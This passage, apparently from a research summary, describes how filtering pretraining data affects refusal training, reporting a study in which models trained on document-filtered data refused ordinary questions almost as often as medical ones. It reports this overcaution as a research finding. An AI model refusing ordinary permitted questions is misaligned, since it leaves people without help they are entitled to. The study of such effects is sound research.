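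Filtering pretraining data can also change how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. After they removed individual medical words and phrases from pretraining, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. After they removed whole documents, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that a filtered model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This would also limit how selective its refusals can be, since their filtered models were poor at telling one medical specialty from another. A company that wanted its model to answer questions about vaccines but refuse questions about enhancing viruses might find this harder after filtering out both topics.
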